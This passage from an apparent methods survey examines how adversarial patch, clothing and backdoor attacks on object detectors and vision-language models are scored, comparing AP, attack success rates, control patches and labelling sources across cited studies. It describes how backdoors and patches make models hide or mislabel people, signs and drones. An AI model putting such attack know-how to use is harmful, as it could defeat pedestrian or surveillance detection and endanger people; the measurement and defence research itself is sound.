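Ambiguous objects such as mannequins need a different solution, since neither "person" nor "not a person" is clearly right. Taiana and colleagues mark them as regions to ignore. A detection counts as neither right nor wrong if more than half of its area lies in such a region, and a region without a detection doesn't count as a miss. In the street photograph, AP is 0.667 if the poster is ignored, compared with 0.556 if it is labeled as background and 0.750 if it is labeled as a person.

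### Loose boxes and different conventions

Annotators also disagree about where an object ends. For *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), a large collection of labelled photographs, annotators redrew 1% of the boxes that earlier annotators had verified but not drawn by hand. The two versions had an average IoU of 0.77. At that IoU, a detector that reproduced the redrawn box perfectly would pass only six of COCO's ten thresholds when scored against the verified box.

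Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, compared COCO with Sama-COCO, a relabelling of the same images with tighter outlines and fewer objects grouped as crowds. They scored COCO's boxes against the new labels, as if a detector had predicted them, and got an mAP of only 47.0%, and 62.4% at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

AP makes the disagreement between the two sets of annotations look larger than it is. Annotated boxes have no confidence scores, so the doubtful ones can't be ranked last, and AP is roughly precision times recall. If both were 79%, AP would be about 62%. Still, the two sets differ on a considerable share of objects, even at the lenient threshold.

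Some of the differences come from the instructions. The Sama-COCO annotators were supposed to ignore objects smaller than 10 × 10 pixels, but some deleted the existing COCO boxes for such objects and others left them. The number of objects they had to mark before calling the rest a crowd also changed during the project.

Detectors pick up these conventions in training. Zimmermann and colleagues trained the same Faster R-CNN design on each set of labels:

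| Training labels | mAP on COCO labels | mAP on Sama-COCO labels |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 40.3% | 39.1% |
| Sama-COCO | 38.4% | 40.9% |

Each version scores best on the labels it was trained on, so the choice of test labels determines which one scores higher. Correcting the training labels has a similarly sized effect. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) reports that training on COCO labels refined using a model's predictions raised Faster R-CNN's AP on Sama-COCO from 34.3% to 35.4%.

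An IoU threshold of 0.5 removes much of the effect of loose outlines. Singh and colleagues refined the outlines in COCO without adding objects, and the average score of four models rose from 49.6% to 57.3%. These scores are for outlines rather than boxes. The models scored about the same on the original and refined labels at 0.5, and almost all of the difference appeared at strict thresholds. Researchers who report the ten-threshold average for an attack should therefore also report AP at 0.5.

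Singh and colleagues also found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines with different class names, such as an armchair labelled both "chair" and "couch". These pairs matter little for attacks that hide people, but in a mislabelling test, a change from "couch" to "chair" on such an object may count as an error even though both names are reasonable.

### False boxes on the patch

Annotations determine which objects count, but a researcher still has to decide how to treat false detections that the patch causes. Labarbarie and colleagues showed in 2022 that this decision can completely change the result.

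They tested three patches on YOLOv2 with PASCAL VOC images and reported AP for the "person" class. Each patch was a 100 × 100 pixel square in the corner of a 416 × 416 image, where it covered no person, so it could hide people only by affecting how the detector used the surrounding scene. DPatch is trained to make the detector output a single object at the patch's position. Lee and Kolter's patch increases the detector's ordinary training loss, and Saha and colleagues' patch lowers the probability of one class.

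In the table, the first figure in each cell counts false boxes on the patch and the second leaves them out.

| Patch | Top-left corner, as in training | Same corner, YOLOv2 with other weights | Bottom-right corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 76.13% | 80.01% |
| DPatch | 71.42% / 75.01% | 73.34% / 75.25% | 70.61% / 77.87% |
| Lee and Kolter | 10.56% / 74.36% | 60.35% / 75.42% | 53.02% / 78.73% |
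| Saha and colleagues | 59.36% / 59.47% | 75.55% / 75.55% | 74.28% / 75.87% |

In the training position, Lee and Kolter's patch lowers AP by 65.6 points if the false boxes count and by 1.8 points if they don't. The detector evidently still finds nearly all the people it found before, but it also reports "people" on the patch with higher confidence than the real ones. For example, if a detector found 85% of the people but also produced seven false boxes for every person found, all ranked above the real people, precision would never exceed 1/8 and AP would be about 10.6%.

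The fall in YOLOv3's mAP from 55.4% to 13.8% that Lee and Kolter reported may come largely from false boxes too, although they used a different detector and scored all classes. Their loss also increases when the detector reports an object where the annotations have none, so the optimisation can succeed without hiding anything.

The patch of Saha and colleagues scores almost the same whether or not false boxes count, because it actually hides people. It is much weaker than the other attack when they count and much stronger when they don't. But its effect almost disappears when the detector has different weights. Labarbarie and colleagues list the same clean AP for both sets of weights, so the remaining drop of 0.6 points is too small to interpret.

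#### Two clean baselines

The clean AP is 76.13% for one corner and 80.01% for the other, even though the detector, dataset and class are the same. Labarbarie and colleagues used only pictures in which no annotated person overlaps the patch, so moving the patch changed which images were tested.

Each score should therefore be compared with the baseline for its own images. Without false boxes, the detector's AP is 77.87% with DPatch in the bottom-right corner. That is 2.1 points below the correct baseline, but it would look like an improvement over the wrong baseline of 76.13%.

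Saha and colleagues apply the same exclusion separately for each class, which leaves 1,286 of 2,097 images for "person" and 87 of 127 for "cow". Their mAP is an average over classes tested on different sets of images, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary PASCAL VOC score. The exclusion probably also removes many close-ups of people.

The adversarial patches lowered the average AP from 76.04% on clean images to 55.42%. White and random patches left it at 76.33% and 76.20%, so the drop did not come from the patches covering part of the image.

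#### The filtering rule

The rule for false boxes comes from Saha and colleagues, who delete every false positive that overlaps the patch before calculating AP. They reason that an attacker can lower mAP by adding false detections or by removing correct ones. Adding false detections requires only a patch that looks like a very obvious object, but they wanted to know whether a patch can hide objects elsewhere in the image. They also consider it more dangerous for a self-driving car to miss a pedestrian than to detect one that isn't there.

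That choice is reasonable for their question, but false detections can matter too. A car may brake for a person who isn't there, and a surveillance operator may stop trusting the alarms. Reporting both scores, as Labarbarie and colleagues do, helps readers with either concern.

Researchers also need to define "overlaps". Saha and colleagues give no minimum, so their rule could delete a large false box that only touches the edge of the patch. *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographs of printed patches, has a more precise rule, but uses it to count the detections that a patch causes instead of deleting them. A predicted box counts if its IoU with the patch is at least 0.10 and it is no more than twice the size of the patch. A square box entirely inside a 100 × 100 pixel patch would need to be at least about 32 × 32 pixels.

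The rule works less well for patches that people wear. An attack may shrink the box around a person until its IoU with the annotation falls below 0.5. The filter then deletes the box as a false positive on the patch. The person still counts as missed, but the evidence that the detector partly found them is lost. For worn patches, it is probably better to keep all boxes in the main score and report separately how many unmatched ones lie on a patch.

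### The same attack under both kinds of labels

A limited literature search found no study that scores the same attack on the same images against both annotations and the detector's own clean output. The worked examples in the earlier sections show only what is possible, so how much the two scores differ in practice is unknown.

Such a comparison would take little extra work, because a researcher who has saved the detector's boxes for the clean, control and attacked images can score them against both sets of labels without running the detector again. The patches should go on annotated people, including those the detector misses, so that both scores come from the same images. INRIA would be the most useful dataset to start with, because many self-referenced results already exist for it and Taiana and colleagues have published more complete labels.

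## Defining a successful attack

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which an attack worked. It is easier to explain than a drop in AP, but an ASR of 70% may mean different things in different papers. Even with the same annotations, researchers have to choose what counts as a case, which cases go into the denominator, and how much of the detector's output has to disappear for an attack to count as a success.

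### Objects, images and frames

The simplest unit for measuring an attack's success is the individual object. *ColorFD* (2026), an attack on detectors for aerial and satellite images, counts a target as hidden if the detector outputs no valid prediction of the same class for it.

Other papers count images, but their rules for which images count can differ greatly. *DETOUR* (2026) studies backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a detector's training so that a chosen mark later triggers errors. It counts an image as a success only if every object of the target class vanishes or, in another version, if every object in the image does. Cao and colleagues count an image if at least one person vanishes.

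Suppose every image shows four people, and a patch hides each of them with a probability of one half, independently of the others:

| Rule | ASR |
|---|---|
| Share of people hidden | 50% |
| Share of images with at least one person hidden | 93.75% |
| Share of images with everyone hidden | 6.25% |

With more people per image, the two image-level rates move even further apart, so they partly measure how crowded the dataset is.

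Filmed tests usually count the frames in which the attack succeeds. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so 30 successes within a second are weaker evidence than 30 successes in separate photographs. Cao and colleagues therefore also report the longest run of consecutive frames in which the detector misses a pedestrian. It was 69 frames (2.3 seconds) for their own patch and at most 12 for three others. When a car is approaching someone, consecutive misses probably matter more than the same number of scattered misses.

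### The denominator

In the earlier example with 1,000 annotated people, the detector finds 800 of them on the clean images and outputs 50 false boxes. Under attack it still finds 240 of the 800, along with 20 of the false boxes and 30 people it had missed before. That gives three success rates:

| Denominator | "Success" without an attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All annotated people | 200/1,000 = 20% | 730/1,000 = 73% |
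| Annotated people found on the clean images | 0/800 = 0% | 560/800 = 70% |
| The detector's own clean boxes | 0/850 = 0% | 590/850 = 69.4% |

Dividing by all annotated people counts the 200 people the detector missed without the patch as successes for the attack. *AdvScene* (2026), which tests patches under a range of viewing conditions, therefore reports an "attack gain" next to the raw ASR to isolate the failures that the patch adds. In this example, subtracting the miss rate without the patch from the raw ASR gives 53 points, the same as the fall in recall.

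Restricting the test to people found on the clean images solves the same problem. This conditional rate starts at 0%, as the self-referenced rate does, but it includes only clean detections that match an annotation. Human annotations therefore still define which detections are correct and where the boxes should be. In the earlier case of a patch that removes only the 50 false boxes, the self-referenced rate is 5.9% and the conditional rate is 0%.

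However, the score covers only people the detector found before the attack. The 200 others are probably smaller, further away or partly hidden, so the rate describes the easier cases. It can also be misleading when used to compare detectors. If one detector finds 500 of the 1,000 people and loses 150 of them to a patch, while another finds 900 and loses 360, the second has the higher ASR (40% compared with 30%), although it still finds 540 people and the first finds only 350.

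A paper can fix this by reporting how many objects its test excluded. For example, if an attack hid 70% of the 800 people found on clean images, and the test excluded 200 others, a reader can work out that the detector still finds between 240 and 440 of the 1,000 people under attack.

### Conditional success on road signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, built a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, it stores the geometry and lighting needed to paste a patch on realistically. The reference labels come from an annotated dataset, with sign classes that a model proposed and the researchers checked and corrected. Their success rate is conditional:

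ASR = (signs detected without the patch but not with it) / (signs detected without the patch)

A sign counts as not detected if the detector misses it or gives it the wrong class, so the rate combines vanishing and mislabelling. Because the rate depends on thresholds, Hingun and colleagues also report mAP and the false negative rate (FNR), the share of all annotated signs that the detector misses. For the FNR, they choose the confidence threshold that best balances precision and recall on separate validation images, so the attack results don't influence the threshold.

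The table shows results for a 10 × 10 inch patch on a simpler version of the benchmark, which groups signs into 11 classes by shape and size. The last column is for artificial signs pasted onto photographs, a common test in earlier work.

| Detector | FNR without patch | FNR with patch | Increase | ASR | ASR on artificial signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2% | 50.5% | 30.3 | 39.2% | 73.1% |
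| YOLOF | 17.1% | 48.6% | 31.5 | 38.9% | 88.6% |
| DINO | 12.8% | 36.2% | 23.4 | 28.0% | 56.9% |

The Faster R-CNN result is a success rate of 51% if you count all misses, 30% if you count added misses, or 39% if you count lost detections. The text of the paper gives an increase of only 8 to 12 points for this version, which doesn't match its table. In the main version, with 100 classes, the same patch raises the FNR by 11 to 18 points.

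Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches on road signs are less effective than earlier work suggested, and that results on artificial signs don't predict results on real ones. The comparison supports both points, since attacks succeed roughly twice as often on artificial signs as on real ones for all three detectors. The results include no control patch, so some of the remaining losses may come from the patch covering the sign.

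A conditional rate also can't show that a patch made signs easier to detect. After adversarial training, DINO has an FNR of 6.1% on signs without a patch and only 1.1% on signs with one, so it finds signs more easily when they have a patch. Its ASR of 0.1% suggests only that it is almost perfectly robust. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to the patches in its training images.

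### Weakened detections and surviving labels

In *DISPATCH*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) tested a defence on film of a person with a printed patch. They counted the attack as successful unless the detector boxed the person with a confidence above 0.9 and an IoU above 0.5. They reasoned that everyone in the film was clearly visible and should get a high confidence.

Without a defence, the patch succeeded in 80% to 100% of frames against YOLOv3, depending on the lighting, and in 36% to 43% against Faster R-CNN. But at the threshold used, a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.85 counts as a success, even though a surveillance system with a cut-off of 0.5 would still report the person. The success rates could be much lower at an ordinary threshold.

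Mislabelling attacks raise a different problem, because a detector can give an object the attacker's class and still output a second box with the right one. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, criticise success rates that check only for the wrong label. They add a true detection rate (TDR), the share of attacked objects that the detector still reports under their original class. On COCO, at an IoU of 0.5, they compared their own backdoor with an earlier one called BadDet:

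| Detector | BadDet: ASR | BadDet: TDR | BadDet+: ASR | BadDet+: TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | 99.5% | 3.2% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | 97.3% | 1.5% |

The two attacks have about the same attack success rate (ASR). But FCOS still predicts the correct label for three quarters of the objects, so BadDet replaced the label on only about 24% of them.

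Dunnett and colleagues object to using mAP to measure vanishing attacks because it can be low even when most objects have not vanished. UBA, an earlier backdoor, lowers FCOS's mAP to 4.9%, but only 28.7% of objects vanish. The detector often outputs duplicates or stray boxes near the object, probably because UBA's training data shrinks the boxes of marked objects to zero size. On DINO, by contrast, mAP under UBA is 0.2% and 97.9% of objects vanish.

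The two measures probably don't come from the same images. UBA's original mAP test marks every object at once, while Dunnett and colleagues calculate ASR by marking one object at a time, so that a neighbour's mark can't affect the result. This difference may explain some of the gap on FCOS. Their ASR for vanishing attacks also counts every marked object the detector fails to report, including any it would have missed without the mark, so even 28.7% may be too high.

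### When boxes break up or shrink

Cao and colleagues make a similar complaint about patches that hide people and extend it from mAP to ASR. They define ordinary ASR as 1 minus the share of reference boxes that the detector still matches under attack. The reference boxes are the detector's own predictions on clean images.

Suppose a pedestrian's reference box is 100 pixels wide and 300 tall. Under attack, the detector draws a 100 × 135 pixel box around only the head and chest, so the IoU is 0.45. At the usual threshold, the person counts as missed and the box counts as a false positive. If the detector adds another box of the same size around the legs, precision falls further, although the two boxes now cover most of the body. Cao and colleagues count neither case as a successful attack because, as noted earlier, a car would still brake.

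Their alternative, the practical attack success rate (PASR), counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches the reference box at all. For a reference box g,

A(g) = 1 if IoU(g, d) = 0 for every predicted box d, and A(g) = 0 otherwise

An image counts as a success if A(g) = 1 for at least one person in it, and

PASR = (images with at least one hidden person) / T

where T is the number of test images in which the detector reports a person to begin with. The any-one rule comes from road safety, since missing a single pedestrian can be enough for a collision. Cao and colleagues cite a US regulation on automatic emergency braking that requires a 100% pass rate in its tests.

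#### What the stricter measure changes

The table compares P3A, which Cao and colleagues designed, with the T-SEA patch and a random patch. They trained both adversarial patches on YOLOv2 and averaged the results over eight datasets.

| Detector | Random: PASR / ASR | T-SEA: PASR / ASR | P3A: PASR / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 16.4% / 17.1% | 67.2% / 73.3% | 71.3% / 80.0% |
| YOLOv4 | 18.2% / 13.1% | 23.2% / 26.4% | 31.2% / 34.2% |
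| YOLOv5 | 22.1% / 16.8% | 31.7% / 31.5% | 35.7% / 36.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1% / 17.0% | 26.0% / 32.4% | 47.5% / 52.6% |

The choice of measure matters most for T-SEA on Faster R-CNN. Of the 14 trained patches Cao and colleagues tested on that detector, T-SEA is the second strongest by mAP, which it lowers to 53.4%, but the weakest by PASR, where it scores only 3 points above random noise.

Results on INRIA also support the argument about broken boxes. T-SEA has an average ASR of 53.4% but a PASR of 24.5% across seven detectors it was not trained on. If none of the people it "hid" had any box left on them, far more images should contain an undetected person. In most cases, some box probably still overlapped the person.

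But PASR isn't always lower than ASR, because it is stricter about each person and more lenient about each image. With the random patch, PASR exceeds ASR on seven of the eight detectors. Covering people with noise makes a detector miss someone in about a fifth of the images, so a PASR of 25% is hard to interpret without a control. P3A also has an advantage on PASR, since its training loss lowers the overlap with a person's box as well as the confidence. But P3A leads on ordinary ASR too, so this advantage doesn't explain its whole lead.

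#### A crowded street

PASR can overstate or understate an attack's success when several people are in view. Suppose two people stand side by side, each with a box of 100 × 300 pixels, and one box starts 80 pixels to the right of the other, so the boxes have an IoU of 0.11. If a patch hides one person completely and the detector still finds the other, PASR counts the attack on the hidden person as a failure because the neighbour's box overlaps that person's reference box.

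Two larger scenes show how far the measures can diverge:

| Scene | Ordinary ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|
| Five people in a tight group; the detector finds only the one in the middle, whose box touches the other four | 80% | 0% |
| Ten people standing apart; the detector loses one distant figure | 10% | 100% |

As written, the formula doesn't restrict the predicted boxes to people, so an attack that hides a pedestrian would also count as a failure if the detector found a bus behind them.

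A researcher could fix the neighbour problem by first matching predictions to people in the usual way, then checking whether any unmatched box overlaps the person who seems to be missing. A neighbour's box would then be matched to the neighbour, but the attack would still count as a failure if fragments of the missing person's own box remained.

The any-one rule is harder to repair. Cao and colleagues justify it by the danger of missing a pedestrian in or near the car's path, but the rule treats a person far down the pavement the same way. Counting only people within a certain distance or above a certain size would fit their reasoning better. They also claim that any overlapping box makes a car cautious, but this is an assumption, because they measured detections and not braking.

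### Comparing detectors with vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written request and answer in text, which can include the coordinates of a box. They often give one box and no confidence score, so AP is a poor fit. Liang and colleagues compare eleven detectors and vision-language models by checking whether any box the model outputs matches the person, a test that applies to both kinds of model. They use images with exactly one annotated person, which avoids the neighbour problem, and count unreadable output as a failure.

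They report the conditional success rate described earlier, with a grey patch as the control, and divide the failures into three kinds: no box at all, a box on the patch, and a box that matches neither the person nor the patch. Five of the models, each attacked with a patch trained on it:

| Model | Type | Conditional ASR | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
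| Grounding DINO (base) | Detector with text input | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

The YOLO11s result limits how widely Cao and colleagues' argument applies. At most 5.5 of its 78.3 points can come from shrunken or displaced boxes, because in the other cases the detector reports no person at all. Such boxes may be more common when a patch transfers only partly to a detector it wasn't trained on, which is what Cao and colleagues mostly tested.

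The output format explains much of the difference between the vision-language models. InternVL3-2B starts each box with a special marker, and a patch that makes this marker unlikely removes the box. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates as ordinary text, so the attack can only move its box, and Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate depends heavily on the IoU threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increases that rate from 20.1% to 95.6%, but increases InternVL3-2B's only from 57.7% to 62.8%, which reverses their ranking.

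The failure rate also depends on how the request is worded. With the same patch, MiniCPM-V 4.6 fails on 9.2% of images under the request used in training and on 42.7% under a paraphrase. Its ranking as the most robust model in the study may therefore depend on which wording is tested.

Counting each kind of failure separately can also reveal changes that don't show up in the total. The smaller version of Grounding DINO fails about as often on driving photographs as on the original test images (62.1% compared with 63.6%). But the share of images with no box falls from 49.4% to 8.8%, and misplaced boxes make up most of the other failures. Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous because a system can detect that a box is missing but not that it is wrong. This argument is convincing when the system has already established that someone is there. On an ordinary street, though,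 a car's detector should also return no box when the road is empty, so a missing box may go unnoticed.

### Invented objects

When an attack makes a detector report an object that isn't there, annotators have nothing to draw a box around. For patch attacks, researchers can use the patch's bounding box as the ground truth.

*APRICOT* contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, each designed to make a detector report an object such as an apple or a suitcase. A patch succeeds if it produces at least one detection with a confidence above 0.30 that meets the overlap and size limits described in the previous section. The minimum IoU is only 0.10 because a patch may produce a cluster of small boxes. The size limit is needed because nobody annotated the ordinary objects in the photographs, and a correct box around a bench would otherwise count as a success for a patch lying on it.

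When tested on the detector they were made for, patches photographed in the real world produced a detection of the intended class in 3% to 17% of the photographs and a detection of any class in 20% to 43%. Square patches were often detected as kites or televisions and round ones as umbrellas or doughnuts, so a brightly coloured card with no adversarial pattern might cause some of the same errors. The higher figures therefore need a card like this as a control.

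Ma and colleagues test defences on the same photographs and report two measures. One is *APRICOT*'s success rate, although they describe it without the size limit. The other is mAP at an IoU of 0.5, with the patch treated as the object to detect, so a lower value means a better defence.

AP is a questionable choice because extra false boxes lower it. Suppose a detector confidently reports three objects on a 100 × 100 pixel patch, each in a 40 × 40 pixel box. Each box has an IoU of 0.16 with the patch, so the attack succeeds under *APRICOT*'s rule, but AP is 0, the same as for a perfect defence. Correct detections of real objects elsewhere in the photograph also lower AP if they stay in the ranking.

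The two measures can rank defences differently. When detections of any class are counted, NutNet has the better mAP against patches on Faster R-CNN (8.7%, compared with 11.4% for DISPATCH), but DISPATCH has the better success rate (32.7%, compared with 33.8% for NutNet). Lower is better on both measures. The success rate is more relevant because it measures whether the detector still reports something on the patch.

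Attacks that alter the whole image have no patch to use as the reference. Researchers can instead count the predicted boxes that match no annotation and subtract the same count for the clean image. The subtraction matters because some of those boxes will be on real objects that the annotators missed.

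## Labels for filmed tests, simulators and unannotated images

The standard datasets come with annotations, but security camera footage and film of someone in a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern don't. Reference labels for such images can come from people, a simulator or another detector. These sources differ in how much effort they take and in how much the labels depend on what a detector finds.

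### Filmed tests

#### A known person in every frame

Researchers who film their own tests know who is in each frame. If one person stays in view throughout, every frame has the label "one person", and a frame counts as a miss if the detector detects no one. These labels require no manual annotation and don't depend on a detector's output.

Labels that record only whether a person is in the frame don't show where the person is. If the detector misses the person but mistakes a coat stand for one, the frame counts as a correct detection, and the attack looks weaker than it was. Footage of the empty room can reveal false alarms of this kind, but not those that the patch itself causes.

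#### Boxes drawn by hand

For their filmed tests of adversarial clothing, Hu, Huang and colleagues recorded three people turning slowly in a circle two metres from the camera, once in a laboratory and once on a brick walkway. For each garment, they took 32 frames from each of the six films and labelled all 192 by hand. The attack succeeds on a frame if no "person" box above the confidence threshold has an IoU over 0.5 with the labelled box.

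Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, used the same kind of labels to test printed shirts and trousers against several defences. They filmed two actors turning in a circle and took evenly spaced frames. The success rates in their main filmed comparison are all multiples of 1/128, so each rate probably comes from 128 frames.

If each frame shows one person and each box takes ten seconds to draw, annotators can label 192 frames by hand in about half an hour. These labels don't depend on any detector unless the annotators start from a detector's boxes and only correct them.

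The bigger limitation is that the 192 frames show only three people in two places. The measured success rate also depends on the mix of viewing angles. Against YOLOv2, the clothing of Hu, Huang and colleagues works almost every time from the front and back but less often from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern. A film with more side views would give a lower success rate for the same garment.

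#### Misses that the patch did not cause

Hand-drawn boxes show that the detector missed someone but not why, so a raw success rate includes people the detector would have missed without the attack.

Hu, Huang and colleagues tested a control garment with random colours, which had a low "success rate" on YOLOv2 and scored zero on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. Correcting for it therefore changes their main results little, but it matters for their adversarial skirt on YOLOv2, where the skirt scored only 0.287 and the random clothing scored 0.092, about a third as much.

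The filmed results of Zhang, Hu and colleagues include no plain or random clothing for comparison. This matters little for a success rate of 96%, but it matters more for the set of clothes that succeeded on only 5.47% of frames, or about 7 in 128, against a detector with adversarial training. The detector might have missed the actors in those frames whatever they wore. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that this detector did worse as the actors moved further away, and suggest that it is poor at detecting small objects. If so, the success rate at long range partly measures that weakness rather than the effect of the clothes.

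Paired footage corrects for this. The researcher films the same person making the same movements in the same place, with and without the patch. For example:

| Shirt | Frames | Frames in which the detector misses the person | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| With the patch | 300 | 195 | 65% |

The raw success rate is 65%, but the patch added only 50 points. If the miss rate is m<sub>0</sub> without the patch and m<sub>1</sub> with it, and the patch never helps the detector, then the share of otherwise successful detections that the patch prevents is

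(m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − m<sub>0</sub>) = (0.65 − 0.15)/0.85 = 59%

This compares two rates rather than individual frames, since nobody moves identically in two takes. The comparison works only if both films have a similar mix of angles, distances and lighting.

In their shirt test, Hu, Kung and colleagues report 100% recall without the adversarial shirt, so there would be no natural misses to subtract. But that figure is informative only if a person made the labels, because scoring the film against the detector's own clean output would also give 100%.

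#### One film with the patch visible and hidden

*DAP* puts both conditions in one film. A participant about three metres from the camera wore a shirt with the patch and sometimes covered it with a hand. For each frame, the researchers recorded whether the patch was visible and whether YOLOv3-tiny found the person. They interpret their main figure, 92.01%, as the share of misses caused by the patch, and attribute the other 7.99% to the detector.

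The share of misses that occur while the patch is visible can't show that the patch caused them, because that share depends on how long the patch was visible. Suppose the patch is visible in 900 frames and hidden in 100, and has no effect, so the detector misses the person in 30% of the frames either way. There are then 270 misses with the patch visible and 30 with it hidden, so 90% of the misses occur with the patch visible even though it caused none of them.

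The useful comparison is between the miss rate with the patch visible and the miss rate with it hidden. *DAP* may in fact contain those numbers. It describes its "false positive rate" as the cases where the detector found the person while the patch was visible, which would make the 92.01% a miss rate for frames with a visible patch. The film of a shirt with a naturalistic patch, made by the method of Hu, Kung and colleagues, then looks very different:

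| Patch on the shirt | Missed, patch visible | Missed, patch hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 92.01% | 40.33% | 51.7 points |
| Naturalistic | 57.22% | 56.67% | 0.6 points |

On this reading, the naturalistic patch had almost no effect, although the detector missed the person wearing it more than half the time. The figures are too uncertain to show whether this reading is right. The paper leaves the definitions to a supplement, and the two DAP rates for a visible patch add up to 100.34%, so at least one of them is wrong.

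Covering the patch with a hand is also a poor control, because it changes the person's pose and may leave part of the patch showing. A plain shirt, or one with a control print of the same size, would be better.

#### Leaving objects out of a staged scene

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested patches on an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They had placed the objects themselves, so they knew what belonged in the reference labels. They still made two exclusions after looking at the detectors' output.

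The detectors sometimes reported a dining table with low confidence, depending on the exact camera position. Schack and colleagues left "dining table" out of the labels because the object wasn't one. This reason is sound, and it would still be sound if the detectors had reported a table every time.

Schack and colleagues also excluded the vase, because YOLOv5 detected it weakly or not at all. The vase was in the scene, so the detector's output determined which real objects counted. YOLOv5's average confidence for the vase was 0.141 without a patch and 0 with one. For the six other objects, the patch lowered confidence by 0.61 on average, and including the vase reduces that to 0.54. The paper gives the vase's figures, so readers can include it themselves. It would have been safer to settle the list of objects before running the detector, and to report separately any object that it barely detects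 in the clean scene.

#### Recordings without frame labels

Sometimes nobody can label the recordings precisely. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that find drones by their radio signals. These systems turn a radio recording into an image, with time on one axis and frequency on the other, and an object detector draws boxes around the transmissions.

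For the training data, the drones reported which frequencies they were using. A program that measures signal strength found the start and end of each transmission, and the researchers checked the boxes by hand. This is an unusually good source of labels because most of the information comes from the transmitter and none from an object detector.

The live tests had no precise labels for each frame, so the paper reports the share of signals the detector missed instead of AP. Its definition of a miss still requires an IoU below 0.5, but the paper doesn't explain which boxes the predictions had to match in those tests.

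The researchers recorded the clean and attacked signals one after the other because the timing of a live transmission cannot be repeated exactly. For the drone they wanted to hide, the miss rate was at most 9.6% in the clean recordings and at least 71.5% under attack, a difference too large for natural misses to explain.

The clean recordings matter more for the other drones, which the attack was supposed to leave detectable. The 18.3% that Gazit and colleagues give as the upper limit of the degradation is the miss rate under attack, and the same detector missed 12.3% without the attack. The largest increase in any pair of recordings is 12.1 points.

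With Faster R-CNN, the miss rate for the other drones was lower under attack at all three distances, and at three metres it fell from 14.7% to 6.9%. Chance differences of several percentage points between consecutive recordings seem a more likely explanation than the attack improving detection. Repeating the clean recording a few times would measure this variation. Transmitting ordinary noise at the same power would provide another control. Gazit and colleagues included a noise control only in their digital tests.

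### Simulators

A simulator places every object in the scene, so it can output exact boxes without annotators or a detector. It can also render the same scene twice, with and without the attack, which isn't possible on film. The researcher can then check which objects the detector found without the attack but missed with it.

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the driving simulator CARLA to test 23 attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs against 48 detectors. For each attack on vehicles or people, they rendered 7,200 images, varying the weather, distance, viewing angle and location. They also rendered the same scenes with clean objects and with random noise as a control. Most of the work is building the scenes and converting each attack into a texture the simulator can apply. After that, producing more labelled images takes only computing time.

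#### Clean scores below 100%

Exact labels give the detectors a realistic clean baseline. In *PADetBench*, recall for clean vehicles at an IoU of 0.5 ranges from 74.6% for DETR to 98.5% for YOLOv6. Results from three detectors show that the baseline and the control can matter. The ACTIVE attack covers the whole vehicle with a pattern.

| Detector | Clean recall | Recall with random noise | Recall with ACTIVE |
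|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 74.6% | 32.8% | 23.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6% | 47.9% | 26.8% |
| YOLOv6 | 98.5% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

Lian and colleagues define the success rate as 1 minus the ratio of the attacked score to the clean score. ACTIVE's success rate on Faster R-CNN is 68%, but random noise gives 43%. On DETR, the noise accounts for even more of the effect. Painting a car with any strange pattern evidently confuses some detectors, so a clean car isn't a sufficient control for this kind of attack.

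Some attacks on person detection have negative success rates, because the detectors found more people with the adversarial pattern than without it. Lian and colleagues suggest that the pattern may attract attention. Self-referenced recall couldn't have revealed this, since it starts at 100% and can't rise.

Armory, a software package for testing attacks and defences, includes CARLA scenes viewed from street level and from overhead. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* list the share of objects that disappear from the detector's output with and without an attack. The table shows the results for one patch attack on undefended detectors, some of which also use a depth camera:

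| Scene and camera | Images | Clean mAP | mAP under attack | Objects missing, clean | Objects missing under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, colour | 20 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 16% | 40% |
| Street, colour and depth | 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 3% | 21% |
| Overhead, colour | 15 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 42% | 81% |
| Overhead, colour and depth | 15 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 39% | 72% |

In the third row, 81% of objects are missing under attack, but more than half of those would be missing anyway, so the attack adds 39 points. These test sets are very small, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

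#### Objects that are labelled but hardly visible

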